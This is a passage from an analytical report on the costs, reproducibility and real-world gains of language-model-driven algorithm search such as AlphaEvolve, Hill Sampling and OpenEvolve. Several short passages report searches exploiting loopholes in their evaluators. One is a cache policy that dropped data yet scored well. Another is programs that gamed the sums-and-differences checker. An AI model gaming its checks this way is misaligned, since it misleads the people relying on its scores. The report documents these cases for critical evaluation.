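| Labelling land use in aerial images | 16.4 min (T4 GPU) | 273 | \$137 | \$3 |
| General time-series forecasting | 53.3 min (CPU) | 888 | \$44 | \$8 |
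| Predicting activity in a zebrafish brain | 192.2 min (T4 GPU) | 3,203 | \$1,600 | \$7 |

The cost of model calls varies by less than a factor of three, while the cost of testing varies by a factor of 1,600. For the zebrafish task, testing costs more than 200 times as much as the model calls. At the higher model prices in the test by Georgiev and colleagues, it would still cost almost nine times as much as the model calls. The costs in the CPU rows may be too low, because the supplement doesn't say how many cores each test used.

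The zebrafish task also shows how the compute needed for testing limits what a search can explore. The best earlier method, which predicts the activity from three-dimensional video of the brain, took 36 hours to train on 16 A100 chips. Testing 1,000 such candidates would take 576,000 chip-hours and cost more than \$1 million at \$2 per chip-hour. ERA worked on activity traces extracted from the video, and its best models trained in less than two hours on one T4. They beat the video method at nearly every prediction distance, and a second search, aimed at the remaining one, beat it there too. Using traces was good enough in this case, but nobody knows what a search over video models would have found.

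#### An illustration at 100 compute-hours per candidate

A hypothetical search that tests 1,000 candidates for 100 compute-hours each would use 100,000 compute-hours. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can run tests of this size, but they don't say that any search ran one on every candidate.

Even at 84 cents per candidate, the model calls would cost only \$840. The tests would cost \$5,000 on processor cores at 5 cents an hour and \$200,000 on AI chips at \$2 an hour. A free model would reduce the total by about 14% with processor cores and by less than half a percent with AI chips.

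Time is also an obstacle, since the tests would take a little over four days on 1,000 machines and almost 14 months on ten. A search can't run all the tests at once, because later candidates build on the scores of earlier ones. Novikov and colleagues note that slow tests limit how many successive changes a search can make, unless the system splits each test across many machines.

With an evaluation cascade, a one-hour test might eliminate 900 of 1,000 candidates, and only the other 100 would go on to the 100-hour test. The total would then fall from 100,000 hours to 11,000. This works only if the short test predicts the result of the long one. ShinkaEvolve's developers relied on such a shortcut when they searched for a better training formula by training only small models.

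A \$200,000 search that finds a 1% saving pays off only if the bill it reduces exceeds \$20 million. Large AI developers have bills that large, but most universities and small companies don't, so testing costs can exclude them even when the model is free. This applies mainly to problems where each test requires training a model, running a long simulation or using scarce chips. Most mathematical constructions, and scheduling or packing rules scored on small data sets, are cheap to test, and open-source systems have had most of their published successes on problems like these.

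### Failed runs and tuning

If a run costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $s$, a success costs $C/s$ on average. Developers often report only the cost of a successful run, which understates the average cost of a success when some runs fail. In FunSearch's bin-packing experiment with Weibull-distributed items, all ten runs beat first fit and best fit, so a success cost the same as a run. But only 4 of 140 runs found the cap set of 512 points, so one success took 35 runs on average. A 90% chance of finding it would require about 80 runs.

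Romera-Paredes and colleagues don't say what these 140 runs cost. If each cost as much as the run they priced, the whole experiment cost \$112,000 to \$196,000, or \$28,000 to \$49,000 for each time it reached the record. To their credit, they published the success rate, which this correction requires.

Luck also matters in the cheap open runs. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* concludes that variation between runs is a tighter constraint than the cost of discovery. For each of 36 moments when a run had found a new best program, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program, and the new programs typically reached about three quarters of the original score.

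Searches that find the wrong thing can also use resources that are easy to overlook. Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve exploiting loopholes in their evaluators instead of solving the problem. When this happens, the team has to repair the evaluator and start again, as with the cache policy that dropped data in Google's processor simulator. Georgiev and colleagues also say they got better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice. A figure for the resources used per run leaves out the earlier, less successful attempts that helped them improve the later ones.

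The AlphaEvolve white paper doesn't report how many runs each result needed, or how many searches on Google's systems found nothing useful. Georgiev and colleagues report results on every problem they tried, including the failures, but they don't add up the cost. Their experiments on threads and model choice alone took about 240 runs on one inequality. Outside Google, CodeEvolve's total of about \$110 for nine problems counts only the best run on each.

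An organisation with many problems to work on can tolerate failed runs more easily, because it needs only some of its searches to succeed. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve most effective across a broad set of loosely related problems, and their results improved when one search worked on several related versions of a problem together. A small team with one problem and money for a few runs may find nothing, even if each run is cheap.

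## How much people supplied, and what matching a published result shows

The cost of model calls and machine time doesn't include the work people do before a search starts, such as formulating the problem and writing the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, usually needed up to a few hours to prepare each of their 67 problems for AlphaEvolve. This preparation may matter more than the design of the search system. Two teams tested this in 2026 by replacing the system with something much simpler.

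### Nine problems at \$20 each

Gideoni and colleagues took nine problems on which AlphaEvolve had improved the best known result and gave each of three methods \$20 of model calls per problem. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500–800 rounds. Independent sampling, the simplest method, produced up to 2,000 separate programs. Sequential sampling produced programs in batches of 20, showed the model three random programs from the previous batch each time, and restarted from scratch after ten batches. All three methods used the same prompt, which contained very little expert knowledge.

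| Problem | Better | Size of an answer | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 3 numbers | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 22 numbers | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| 16 points in the plane | lower | 32 numbers | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 78 numbers | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
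| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | no limit | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | no limit | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Erdős overlap problem | lower | no limit | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | no limit | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 11 numbers per sphere | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

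Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent sampling did so on four and two.

Sequential sampling kept up with AlphaEvolve on the four problems with short answers of fixed length. AlphaEvolve stayed ahead on all five where an answer can be much longer. A likely reason is that an ordinary optimization routine can finish a list of 78 numbers once a program sets it up well, whereas a function with thousands of steps leaves room for a long search. Gideoni and colleagues don't know AlphaEvolve's budget but think it was probably much higher than \$20. Their results therefore show that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery helped little at a \$20 budget, but leave open whether a large budget would help on the harder problems.

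The largest gap is on the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, while the simple methods reached 438. According to Gideoni and colleagues, models tend to construct an arrangement directly instead of extending a known one, at least in their first answer.

The other weak spot needs a set $U$ of whole numbers whose differences take many more values than its sums. The score is

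$$1 + \frac{\log\left(|U-U|\,/\,|U+U|\right)}{\log(2\max U + 1)},$$

where $|U-U|$ and $|U+U|$ count the distinct differences and sums. The set {0, 1, 3} has seven differences (0, ±1, ±2 and ±3) and six sums, which gives 1.079. So the simple methods' scores of about 1.12 are much further below AlphaEvolve's 1.158 than they look, because three numbers chosen by hand already get halfway there.

Simple methods also did well outside mathematics. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimization tasks, with 50 programs each. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. The comparison on the mathematical problems uses only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than \$70 per problem.

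### Hill Sampling

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes a method that is almost as simple as that of Gideoni and colleagues but, unlike theirs, builds on the best program so far. In each round, the model rewrites that program, typically 512 times in parallel. If the best new program scores at least as high, it becomes the one to rewrite in the next round. The method has no database, islands or rule for variety. The researchers, who work at Oracle, ran it with open-weight models of 20 to 32 billion parameters on eight NVIDIA H100 chips.

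On the 26 circles, gpt-oss-20b reached 2.63598308 in four and a half hours. On the Erdős problem, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral reached 0.380898 in 12 hours, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. Both results beat the two simple methods of Gideoni and colleagues. On sums and differences, Hill Sampling with OLMo-3.1-32B got 1.1095, which is worse than both simple methods.

This isn't a matched comparison. The models differ, and at the \$2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, Hill Sampling's circle result cost about \$73 and its Erdős result about \$190. Beck and colleagues provide better evidence from tests in which they gave every method the same number of model calls and ran each three times. Rewriting the best program beat repeatedly rewriting the seed program on circles and on the Erdős problem, but made no significant difference on sums and differences.

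They then added features that larger systems use, such as keeping several good programs, favouring unusual ones or evolving separate populations, and tested them on the Erdős problem. None gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. Adjusting the model's parameters during the search didn't help either, because it raised the candidates' average score but lowered the best score. Their training method, which made random changes to the parameters, was cruder than TTT-Discover's, so this doesn't rule out the gains TTT-Discover got from training. They also tested each model on only one of the three main problems, which makes it hard to tell whether a poor result came from the model or the problem.

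### Changing the problem instead of the search

The clearest evidence that the problem formulation matters comes from the uncertainty inequality, the Fourier analysis problem that Gideoni and colleagues rewrote. For a function $f$, let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. If $f$ meets certain conditions, the product of $A(f)$ and the same quantity for the Fourier transform of $f$ can't fall below some constant. Mathematicians don't know the constant, but the product for any suitable function is an upper limit on it, so the aim is to find a function with a small product.

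AlphaEvolve's evaluator accepted only functions of the form

$$f(x) = e^{-\pi x^2}\sum_{n=0}^{3} \alpha_n H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right),$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are standard polynomials named after Charles Hermite. Such a function is its own Fourier transform, which makes the product easy to compute. One of the four coefficients follows from the others, so a search has only three numbers to choose. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with this form. AlphaEvolve reached 0.3521, and so did every method that Gideoni and colleagues tried.

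They then changed the form to allow eight terms instead of four. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the highest one would otherwise have a leading coefficient of $2^{28}$, about 268 million, which is large enough to cause rounding errors. With the same \$20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods found 0.3482. The new formulation improved the result by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had by searching within the old one.

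Gideoni and colleagues made three other problems harder. When they limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, for example, all the methods stopped at 2.514. This is weaker evidence, because a smaller space can't contain a better answer and is usually easier to search completely.

A seed program can unintentionally restrict a search. Beck and colleagues found that their seed program for sums and differences, taken from the AlphaEvolve work, searched only whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets span a range of up to millions. They then ran gpt-oss-20b without the seed program and with a note about the size and spread of the known solution. This run reached about 1.147, which is 99% of AlphaEvolve's score and slightly better than the record before AlphaEvolve. The model, time limit and prompt all changed at once, so the note may not explain the whole result. Beck and colleagues left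 the result out of their main table because of the extra help.

The scoring rule matters too. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, which doesn't distinguish cylinders that nearly touch from those far apart. The search was faster and more successful with a score based on the distances between the cylinders, which improves as they move closer together.

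### Hints and expert users

To measure the effect of hints, Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the 26-circle problem three times with its standard prompt, which includes hints, and three times with a minimal prompt without them. It found its best packing in all three runs with hints and in one of the three without. With only six runs, the difference could be chance. If hints made no difference and four runs were going to succeed anyway, all three hinted runs would be among those four one time in five.

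Hints that help one system can hurt another. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, the score fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct mistakes their own system tends to make. Beck and colleagues report that without the hints and the seed program, Hill Sampling found equally good circle packings but did much worse on the Erdős problem.

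Georgiev and colleagues, who tried far more problems than anyone else, found that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when the user was an expert on the problem. One insightful piece of advice almost always led to significantly better results. They didn't measure this in a controlled test. They add that AlphaEvolve gets as much as it can from the advice while keeping to its gist, which suggests that the user's idea often determines what kind of solution the search will find.

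People also improved on AlphaEvolve's output, as they did with Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a promising construction from complicated surfaces, which Deep Think, another Google system, had trouble analysing. The mathematicians simplified the surfaces by hand, added a probabilistic argument and got a construction better than any previously known, including AlphaEvolve's. Tao wrote it up in a separate paper.

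None of this required Google's hardware, but it did require people who know the field well. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve found its most famous mathematical result, a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices, with only a standard numerical optimizer as its seed program. For some other matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results by putting their own ideas into the seed program.

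The formulation relied on the long-known fact that every method of this kind corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple pieces, with one multiplication for each piece. AlphaEvolve therefore had to improve a program that breaks this table into such pieces, a familiar type of numerical problem. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each solution to the nearest whole or half number so that a successful method would be exact, and the prompt asked for solutions close to such numbers.

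A method that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of Strassen's 49 matters mainly because it also works when the entries are themselves matrices. For example, a 16×16 matrix is a 4×4 matrix of 4×4 blocks. Applied repeatedly, the method multiplies two matrices with $4^k$ rows using $48^k$ multiplications instead of $49^k$. With 1,024 rows, that is about 255 million instead of 282 million, or 10% fewer.

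#### Earlier work

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to find a 48-multiplication algorithm for complex-valued 4×4 matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic point out in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result. His paper appeared in November 2024, six months before the AlphaEvolve white paper, and its title refers to nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical technique.

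AlphaEvolve doesn't seem to have copied Kaporin's method. Dumas and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, who conclude that no change of coordinates turns one method into the other. But Kaporin's work weakens the claim that this record needed frontier resources, because one researcher with standard numerical tools apparently reached the same number of multiplications.

#### Later improvements

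AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and one complex multiplication takes at least three real multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one with only ordinary fractions.

They also counted the additions. If a method splits each matrix into $b \times b$ blocks and uses $m$ multiplications and $a$ additions or simple scalings, then the total number of operations for large matrices with $n$ rows is about

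$$\left(1 + \frac{a}{m - b^2}\right) n^{\log_b m}.$$

Strassen's method has $b = 2$, $m = 7$ and $a = 18$, which gives $7n^{2.807}$. The first version from Dumas and colleagues has $b = 4$, $m = 48$ and $a = 315$, which gives $10.84n^{2.792}$. Its smaller exponent means it needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about six trillion rows, which are larger than anyone could store.

With a further change of coordinates, Dumas and colleagues reduced the constant from 10.84 to 7. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 204 additions and scalings, which lowers the constant to about 5.67. That version needs fewer operations than Strassen's original method, although Strassen's method has faster variants too. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), Dumas, Pernet and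 Sedoglavic also worked on reducing rounding errors. They say that a fast implementation will still need an order of operations that saves memory. The 48-multiplication method is a mathematical record that people are gradually making practical, but nobody has yet shown that it saves computing time in use.

### What a match shows once the answer is public

When a small team reaches AlphaEvolve's score on a published problem, it has usually had help that AlphaEvolve did not have.

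#### Knowing that a better answer exists

Georgiev and colleagues measured this advantage almost by accident, on Nikodym sets in a two-dimensional grid with $q$ points along each side, where $q$ is a perfect square. Mathematicians already had sets of about $q^2 - q^{3/2}$ points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets of size $q^2 - O(q \log q)$. For $q = 101^2$, ignoring constants, the mathematicians' better construction leaves out about 11 times as many points.

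The researchers then repeated the search, telling AlphaEvolve only that a set of about $q^2 - q^{3/2}$ points was possible, not how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a constant multiple of $q^{3/2}$ points, and eventually matched the known size in several different ways. This is a single problem, but a very small change in the prompt had a large effect.

Teams trying to reproduce AlphaEvolve's results routinely include such a hint. The Hill Sampling prompts for sums and differences and for the Erdős problem contain AlphaEvolve's score to 15 or more decimal places, with an instruction to beat it.

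Teams that try to match AlphaEvolve's results also benefit from knowing which problems it improved on. All nine problems in the test by Gideoni and colleagues come from the fifth of AlphaEvolve's original list where it beat the best known result, so they didn't have to run searches on the other four fifths, where AlphaEvolve found nothing better.

#### Answers in the training data

A model may have seen the solution during training. Gideoni and colleagues largely avoided this problem, because Gemini 2.5's training data ends in January 2025, several months before the white paper. The Mistral model that beat AlphaEvolve on the Erdős problem probably hadn't seen AlphaEvolve's solution either, since its version number, 2503, points to March 2025.

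Memorization is harder to rule out for newer models, because Google published AlphaEvolve's constructions online and open-source projects have published programs that reproduce some of them. A model can match a circle packing by remembering which optimization routine works and how to start it, without remembering the packing's 78 numbers.

This problem affects AlphaEvolve too. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction matched one from an earlier paper almost everywhere. This impressed Georgiev and colleagues, partly because they hadn't given AlphaEvolve that paper. But Gemini may have read it during training, so the match could be partly recall.

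One remedy is to test on unsolved problems. The training data can't contain their answers, although it can still contain useful ideas. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes such a benchmark, in which a program checks each proposed solution.

#### The best of many runs

If each run reaches the target with probability $p$, the best of $k$ independent runs reaches it with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. ShinkaEvolve's success rate of one in three without hints would become about 70% if its developers ran it three times and reported the best result. For a mathematical record, repeated runs affect only the resources used, because the validity of a packing doesn't depend on how many attempts came before it.

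A noisy evaluator makes this problem more serious, because the search then picks out lucky scores. Gideoni and colleagues showed this with programs that call a small language model several times to answer one question from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The search methods chose the programs that did best on the 2024 questions, but the accuracy of these programs dropped by more than 10% on the 2025 questions. The accuracy of a program that took the most common of several answers dropped by about 5%. The chosen programs also did worse than during the search when the researchers scored them ten times on the original questions. The same can happen in any search that scores candidates by timing code on a chip.

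#### Margins smaller than the tolerance

On the 26 circles, AlphaEvolve's first result beat the previous record by about 0.002. Claimed records have since become much closer, with Hill Sampling's result beating ThetaEvolve's by 0.0000000075. If the square were a kilometre wide, their total radii would differ by less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

At this scale, a result can depend on how the checker rounds. For their headline figure, Beck and colleagues removed the usual allowance for tiny overlaps and applied the same strict test to two rival results from the web, which both failed. With their circles shrunk slightly to fit, one was worse than Hill Sampling's result and the other was better by about a quadrillionth. Beck and colleagues warn that the order of arithmetic operations can decide whether a packing counts as valid.

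The tolerance also matters for their Erdős result. Their checker recomputes the score and accepts any reported value within 0.0001 of it, but the lead over AlphaEvolve is only 0.000025, so only the recomputed score can support the claim. Some programs for the sums and differences problem had already exploited its checker, and Beck and colleagues had to add checks on the type and size of the numbers.

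### Matches and new records with open-weight models

Once matches and new records are separated, open-weight models have fewer successes than the headlines suggest, but some of them are real.

| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve's latest | Open-weight result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles | 2.634 | 2.635983 | 2.635983 (Hill Sampling, gpt-oss-20b) | match |
| Erdős overlap problem | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 (TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b) | new record |
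| First autocorrelation inequality | 1.5098 | 1.50317 | 1.50287 (TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b) | new record |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8892 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 (TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b) | falls short |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | about 1.147 (gpt-oss-20b with a note on the known solution) | falls short |

The Erdős problem is the best case for open-weight models, because several of them beat AlphaEvolve on it using different methods. Hill Sampling did so with the Mistral model and then, by a wider margin, with gpt-oss-20b, which reached 0.380882 without any training during the search. That is close to the record from TTT-Discover, which used a model about six times as large. AlphaEvolve had improved on the human result by only 0.000003, so its result was probably easy to beat. Google was running it on more than 50 problems at the time and may have spent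 little on this one.

Beating AlphaEvolve doesn't necessarily require a language model. According to Beck and colleagues, Robert Gerbicz and Fan Zheng both found better constructions for sums and differences than AlphaEvolve's, in papers that appeared in May and June 2025, within weeks of the white paper. Georgiev and colleagues write that customised methods or better prompts would probably improve many of their own results, and that some of the white paper's results had already been improved this way. Beating a published AlphaEvolve score therefore shows that an open-weight model can make progress from a known starting point, which people with ordinary tools have also done.

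TTT-Discover's kernel for AlphaFold is the result that depended least on AlphaEvolve. The GPU MODE contest set a time to beat, but nobody had published a faster program that the search could copy. The record did depend on training the model during the search, so a cheap search with an unmodified model was not enough in this case.

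## Whether infrastructure gains can be found and used outside Google

TTT-Discover's AlphaFold kernel came out of a public contest, so the task and scoring method already existed when the search began. Google's data centers and Gemini's training had no such contest. Google's engineers built the evaluators from the company's existing records and machines, and they could install the winning programs in Google's own systems. An outsider who wants similar gains needs a simulator or chips for testing, a production system that will run new code, and engineers who can check it.

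### What Google supplied besides the model

Only Google has the fleet records that its simulator replayed to score the scheduling function, but any organisation that runs its own cluster can log its jobs, and those logs suit its purposes better than Google's would. The simulator is harder to get. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that building one that is cheap to run and accurately models a complex system is "far from trivial". A small company could easily spend more on the simulator than on the search. People without a cluster have no logs, so they can work only on problems with public data, such as the recordings in Google's cache project.

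Outsiders can more easily match Google's timing of code on real chips. Google timed its tiling rule on TPUs, which it also rents to cloud customers. Outsiders lack the matrix shapes that Google collected from the kernel's users, but they can record the shapes in their own models. A kernel usually runs in a fraction of a second, so a single chip can time many candidates.

Google could also install what it found, because Borg already used a function to rank machines and the new function replaced it. Kubernetes, an open-source system that many companies use to run jobs on clusters, similarly rules out the machines that can't run a job, scores the rest, and lets its operators add their own scoring rules. But a team that rents individual machines from a cloud provider can't control how the provider assigns jobs to its hardware, so the provider would get the savings from a better scheduling rule.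 The team does control its own training code, even on rented chips.

Finally, Google had engineers who could check the results. Checking is easy for a short function that only ranks machines. Cheng and colleagues could easily understand the programs in all their case studies, partly because such problems often require changing only a small amount of code. The attention code was much harder to check, and few organisations employ people who can confirm that rewritten compiler output is correct.

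An automated search can take over designing and evaluating algorithms, but not choosing the problem, building the test set-up or writing. Cheng and colleagues asked 31 PhD students in systems research, which covers networks, databases and operating systems, how they spend their time on a project. Designing algorithms took 21.5% and evaluating them 20.1%. Even if these two stages took no time, a project would still last 58.4% as long as before, so researchers would finish at most 1.7 times as many.

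### Systems problems for tens of dollars

Cheng and colleagues ran the open-source OpenEvolve with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used it on problems much like Google's, including scheduling cloud jobs, balancing work between chips and ordering database transactions. Most of the searches matched or beat the best published method within a few hours and cost between a few dollars and tens of dollars.

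In mixture-of-experts models, some experts get more work than others, and the system has to spread them across chips to balance the load. In one search, OpenEvolve found a rebalancing algorithm that runs 5.0 times as fast as the best known one. The speedup applies only to the rebalancing, so the benefit to a company serving such a model depends on how often it rebalances and how long it waits each time.

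Another search concerned spot instances, spare cloud machines that cost less because the provider can take them back at any time. The task was to run jobs on them across several regions of the world. OpenEvolve's rule produced roughly 30% greater savings than a rule by human experts. That isn't the same as a 30% lower bill. If the experts' rule cut a \$100 bill to \$60, a rule with 30% greater savings would cut it to \$48, which is 20% less than \$60. (The abstract of the paper puts the cost reductions at up to 26%.)

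These results are good evidence that people outside the big AI companies can find useful infrastructure improvements cheaply. They provide little evidence about open-weight models, since all three named models are closed. Cheng and colleagues consider the results a lower bound on what such searches can do, because different students ran the case studies without extensively testing the set-up. That seems right for the size of the gains, but less so for their reliability, because careful testing can also reveal that a gain is smaller than it first looked.

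Most searches of this kind run in a simulator instead of the real system. Cheng and colleagues say this is because a real system's code is often too long for a language model to read at once, and a simulator can test a candidate orders of magnitude faster. They also argue that performance problems suit automated search because it is easy to check whether a new algorithm still does its job, for example whether a load balancer schedules every task. But such checks can fail. In Google's own cache project, a policy that dropped data scored well because the compiler had removed the simulator's check. A gain in a simulator is therefore a good reason to try a program on the real system, but it doesn't show that the program will save resources there.

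### Faster GPU kernels

Several groups have searched for faster GPU kernels. *Kernel Forge* (2026), for example, is an open-source tool for models written in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. It records the operations a model performs, has a language model write faster kernels for them, and puts the new kernels back into the model. Tests covered an image classifier, an image generator and two open-weight language models, all on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop computer. With 50 rounds per kernel, some operations ran up to 2.83 times as fast as in PyTorch's eager mode.

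Eager mode runs each operation separately, which makes it a modest baseline. Companies that serve language models to many users often rely on specialised software with expert-written kernels, so they would probably gain less. The effect on a whole model also depends on how much time the operation takes. If it takes 10% of the running time, making it 2.83 times as fast shortens the total by about 6.5%. The two open-weight models in this test were the ones being sped up, and users choose which model writes the kernels.

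*Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also concerns faster PyTorch code, written by a group of language-model agents. *Record-Remix-Replay* (2026) optimizes complete applications. It uses record and replay, an established technique in which a tool saves a kernel's inputs during one run of an application, then runs only that kernel on the saved inputs. A search can therefore time each candidate without running the whole application again. The system combines this with code rewriting by a language model and automatic tuning of compiler and launch settings. On both an AMD MI300A and an NVIDIA H100, its typical and best speedups were higher than OpenEvolve's in every application, and replay made the search much faster. For people with few machines, faster testing may matter more than a better model.

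*KernelFoundry* (2026) compares another search system, also called KernelFoundry, with OpenEvolve on 20 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for GPU kernels written by language models. The average speedup over the benchmark's reference code was 2.73 for KernelFoundry and 2.54 for OpenEvolve. KernelFoundry's higher average comes from a single task, on which it reached 7.96 and OpenEvolve 2.02. OpenEvolve's kernel was faster on 11 of the 20 tasks, though six of those differences were about 1% or less. KernelFoundry's kernel was slower than the reference code on four tasks, and OpenEvolve's on six. In those cases, a user would keep the old kernel and lose only the resources used in the search.

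Researchers in this field also disagree about whether the model or the search matters more. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) surveys recent systems and suggests that progress depends on better search algorithms as well as stronger models and richer feedback. For example, *K-Search* (2026) develops a plan for the algorithm alongside the code, instead of changing the code blindly. Another system trains the model on several versions of a kernel and their measured speeds, so that it can learn why one is faster.

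Open-weight models that specialise in kernels also exist. *KernelBrain* (2026) cites Meta's KernelLLM, published in June 2025, and ByteDance's cudaLLM-8B. Both are on Hugging Face. The clearest measured gain from an open-weight model is still TTT-Discover's contest kernel, but that came from a much larger model.

None of these speedups is comparable to Google's 1% saving on Gemini's training. They come from test machines, benchmarks and a contest, where a kernel has to be fast on the inputs the organisers or developers chose. A kernel in production must also handle unusual inputs, work with the surrounding code and keep working after software updates.

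### Buying the search from Google

Outsiders can also pay Google to run the search through AlphaEvolve's cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the service must start from working code, not a plain-language description or an unfinished program, and it isn't suitable for problems that existing methods solve exactly, such as linear programming. The customer must also write the evaluator, which can be the hardest part. InfoQ quotes a practitioner who had studied several such systems and concluded that good results nearly always came from a very well designed search environment.

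Companies using the service can keep their test data and evaluator private, but not the code they want to improve. In Google Cloud's beginner tutorial, the tutorial code uploads the seed program to Google, whose models then write the candidates. InfoQ suggests that, because the evaluator runs on the customer's own machines, the service is useful to companies with code they can't share, which is only partly true.

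#### The price

Each user needs a licence for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses, but any tier is enough, including a trial (Google Cloud, *Install and Configure AlphaEvolve*). Customers also pay for every candidate the service generates, though neither the launch announcement nor the tutorial lists the rate.

The tutorial's standard mixture sends 70% of requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash and 30% to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At Google Cloud's list prices, this mixture costs an average of \$1.65 per million input tokens and \$9.90 per million output tokens. Model calls for Klarna's nearly 6,000 candidates would therefore cost roughly \$540 if each candidate used as many tokens as a typical one in the open-source mathematical runs, or \$5,600 if each used as many as in the game-playing search. AlphaEvolve's actual charge may be higher, since Google may add a fee for running the search,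 and eWeek's *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock* reports that pay-as-you-go customers of Gemini Enterprise may also pay for memory, computing and storage. Even so, the bill is probably small next to the salaries of the engineers who write the evaluator.

#### What customers gained

The launch announcement by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describes 16 organisations, some of which report a change to a working system while others report only a promising test.

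| Customer | Reported gain | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, payments | twice the training throughput, with better model quality | one of its largest training pipelines |
| FM Logistic, warehousing | warehouse routing improved by 10.4% | over 15,000 km less staff travel |
| Coolblue, online retail | error in 28-day demand forecasts down by over 5% | compared with the forecast in production |
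| JetBrains, programming tools | performance of its code editor up by 15–20% | engineers still decide what to release |
| Kinaxis, supply-chain software | key accuracy measures improved by over 22%, running time down by over 90% | early testing on benchmark data |
| Pebble, AI services | error in predicting GPU performance down by 56% | the company plans to integrate it |
| Oak Ridge, national laboratory | no figure | "an encouraging first step" |

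InfoQ's coverage gives the Kinaxis figures without mentioning that they come from early tests on benchmark data, though it does note that customers or Google supplied every number and that there are no independent benchmarks. Google's announcement also leaves out customers for whom the search found nothing, so readers can't tell from it how often the service works.

Klarna's result is the most relevant to AI development because it concerns the training of a model outside Google. The new code had to produce exactly reproducible results, as financial regulation requires. The whole pipeline's speed doubled, a far larger gain than the 1% Google saved on Gemini's training, probably because Klarna's pipeline had more waste to remove. Google's kernel experts had already spent years on theirs. It is unclear from the account how fast Klarna's pipeline was compared with good standard software, or whether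 the new version is in daily use.

#### Dependence on Google

Customers can use the method without owning a model, but Google chooses the models. The tutorial allows only Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while Google DeepMind's own researchers have used Gemini 4 in their quantum computing project. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes an add-on that lets a coding assistant run the whole process, but it supports only Python. Google also hasn't yet confirmed that the add-on can change several parts of a program at once, which was one of AlphaEvolve's main advances over FunSearch.

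If Google raised its prices or closed the service, customers would keep the programs they had found, which are ordinary code. They could also continue with OpenEvolve, which needs the same two inputs, so the evaluators they own would keep their value.

Customers can also use the service to improve AI models. One example in Google Cloud's documentation uses it to search for better settings for fine-tuning Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, on rented GPUs. Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, costs far less than training a model from scratch, so a small company can afford to test many settings.

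### The same percentage at different scales

The 0.7% that Google recovered with its scheduling function would be worth very different amounts on other clusters. If a cluster has $M$ accelerators and each costs \$2 an hour, the recovered capacity is worth

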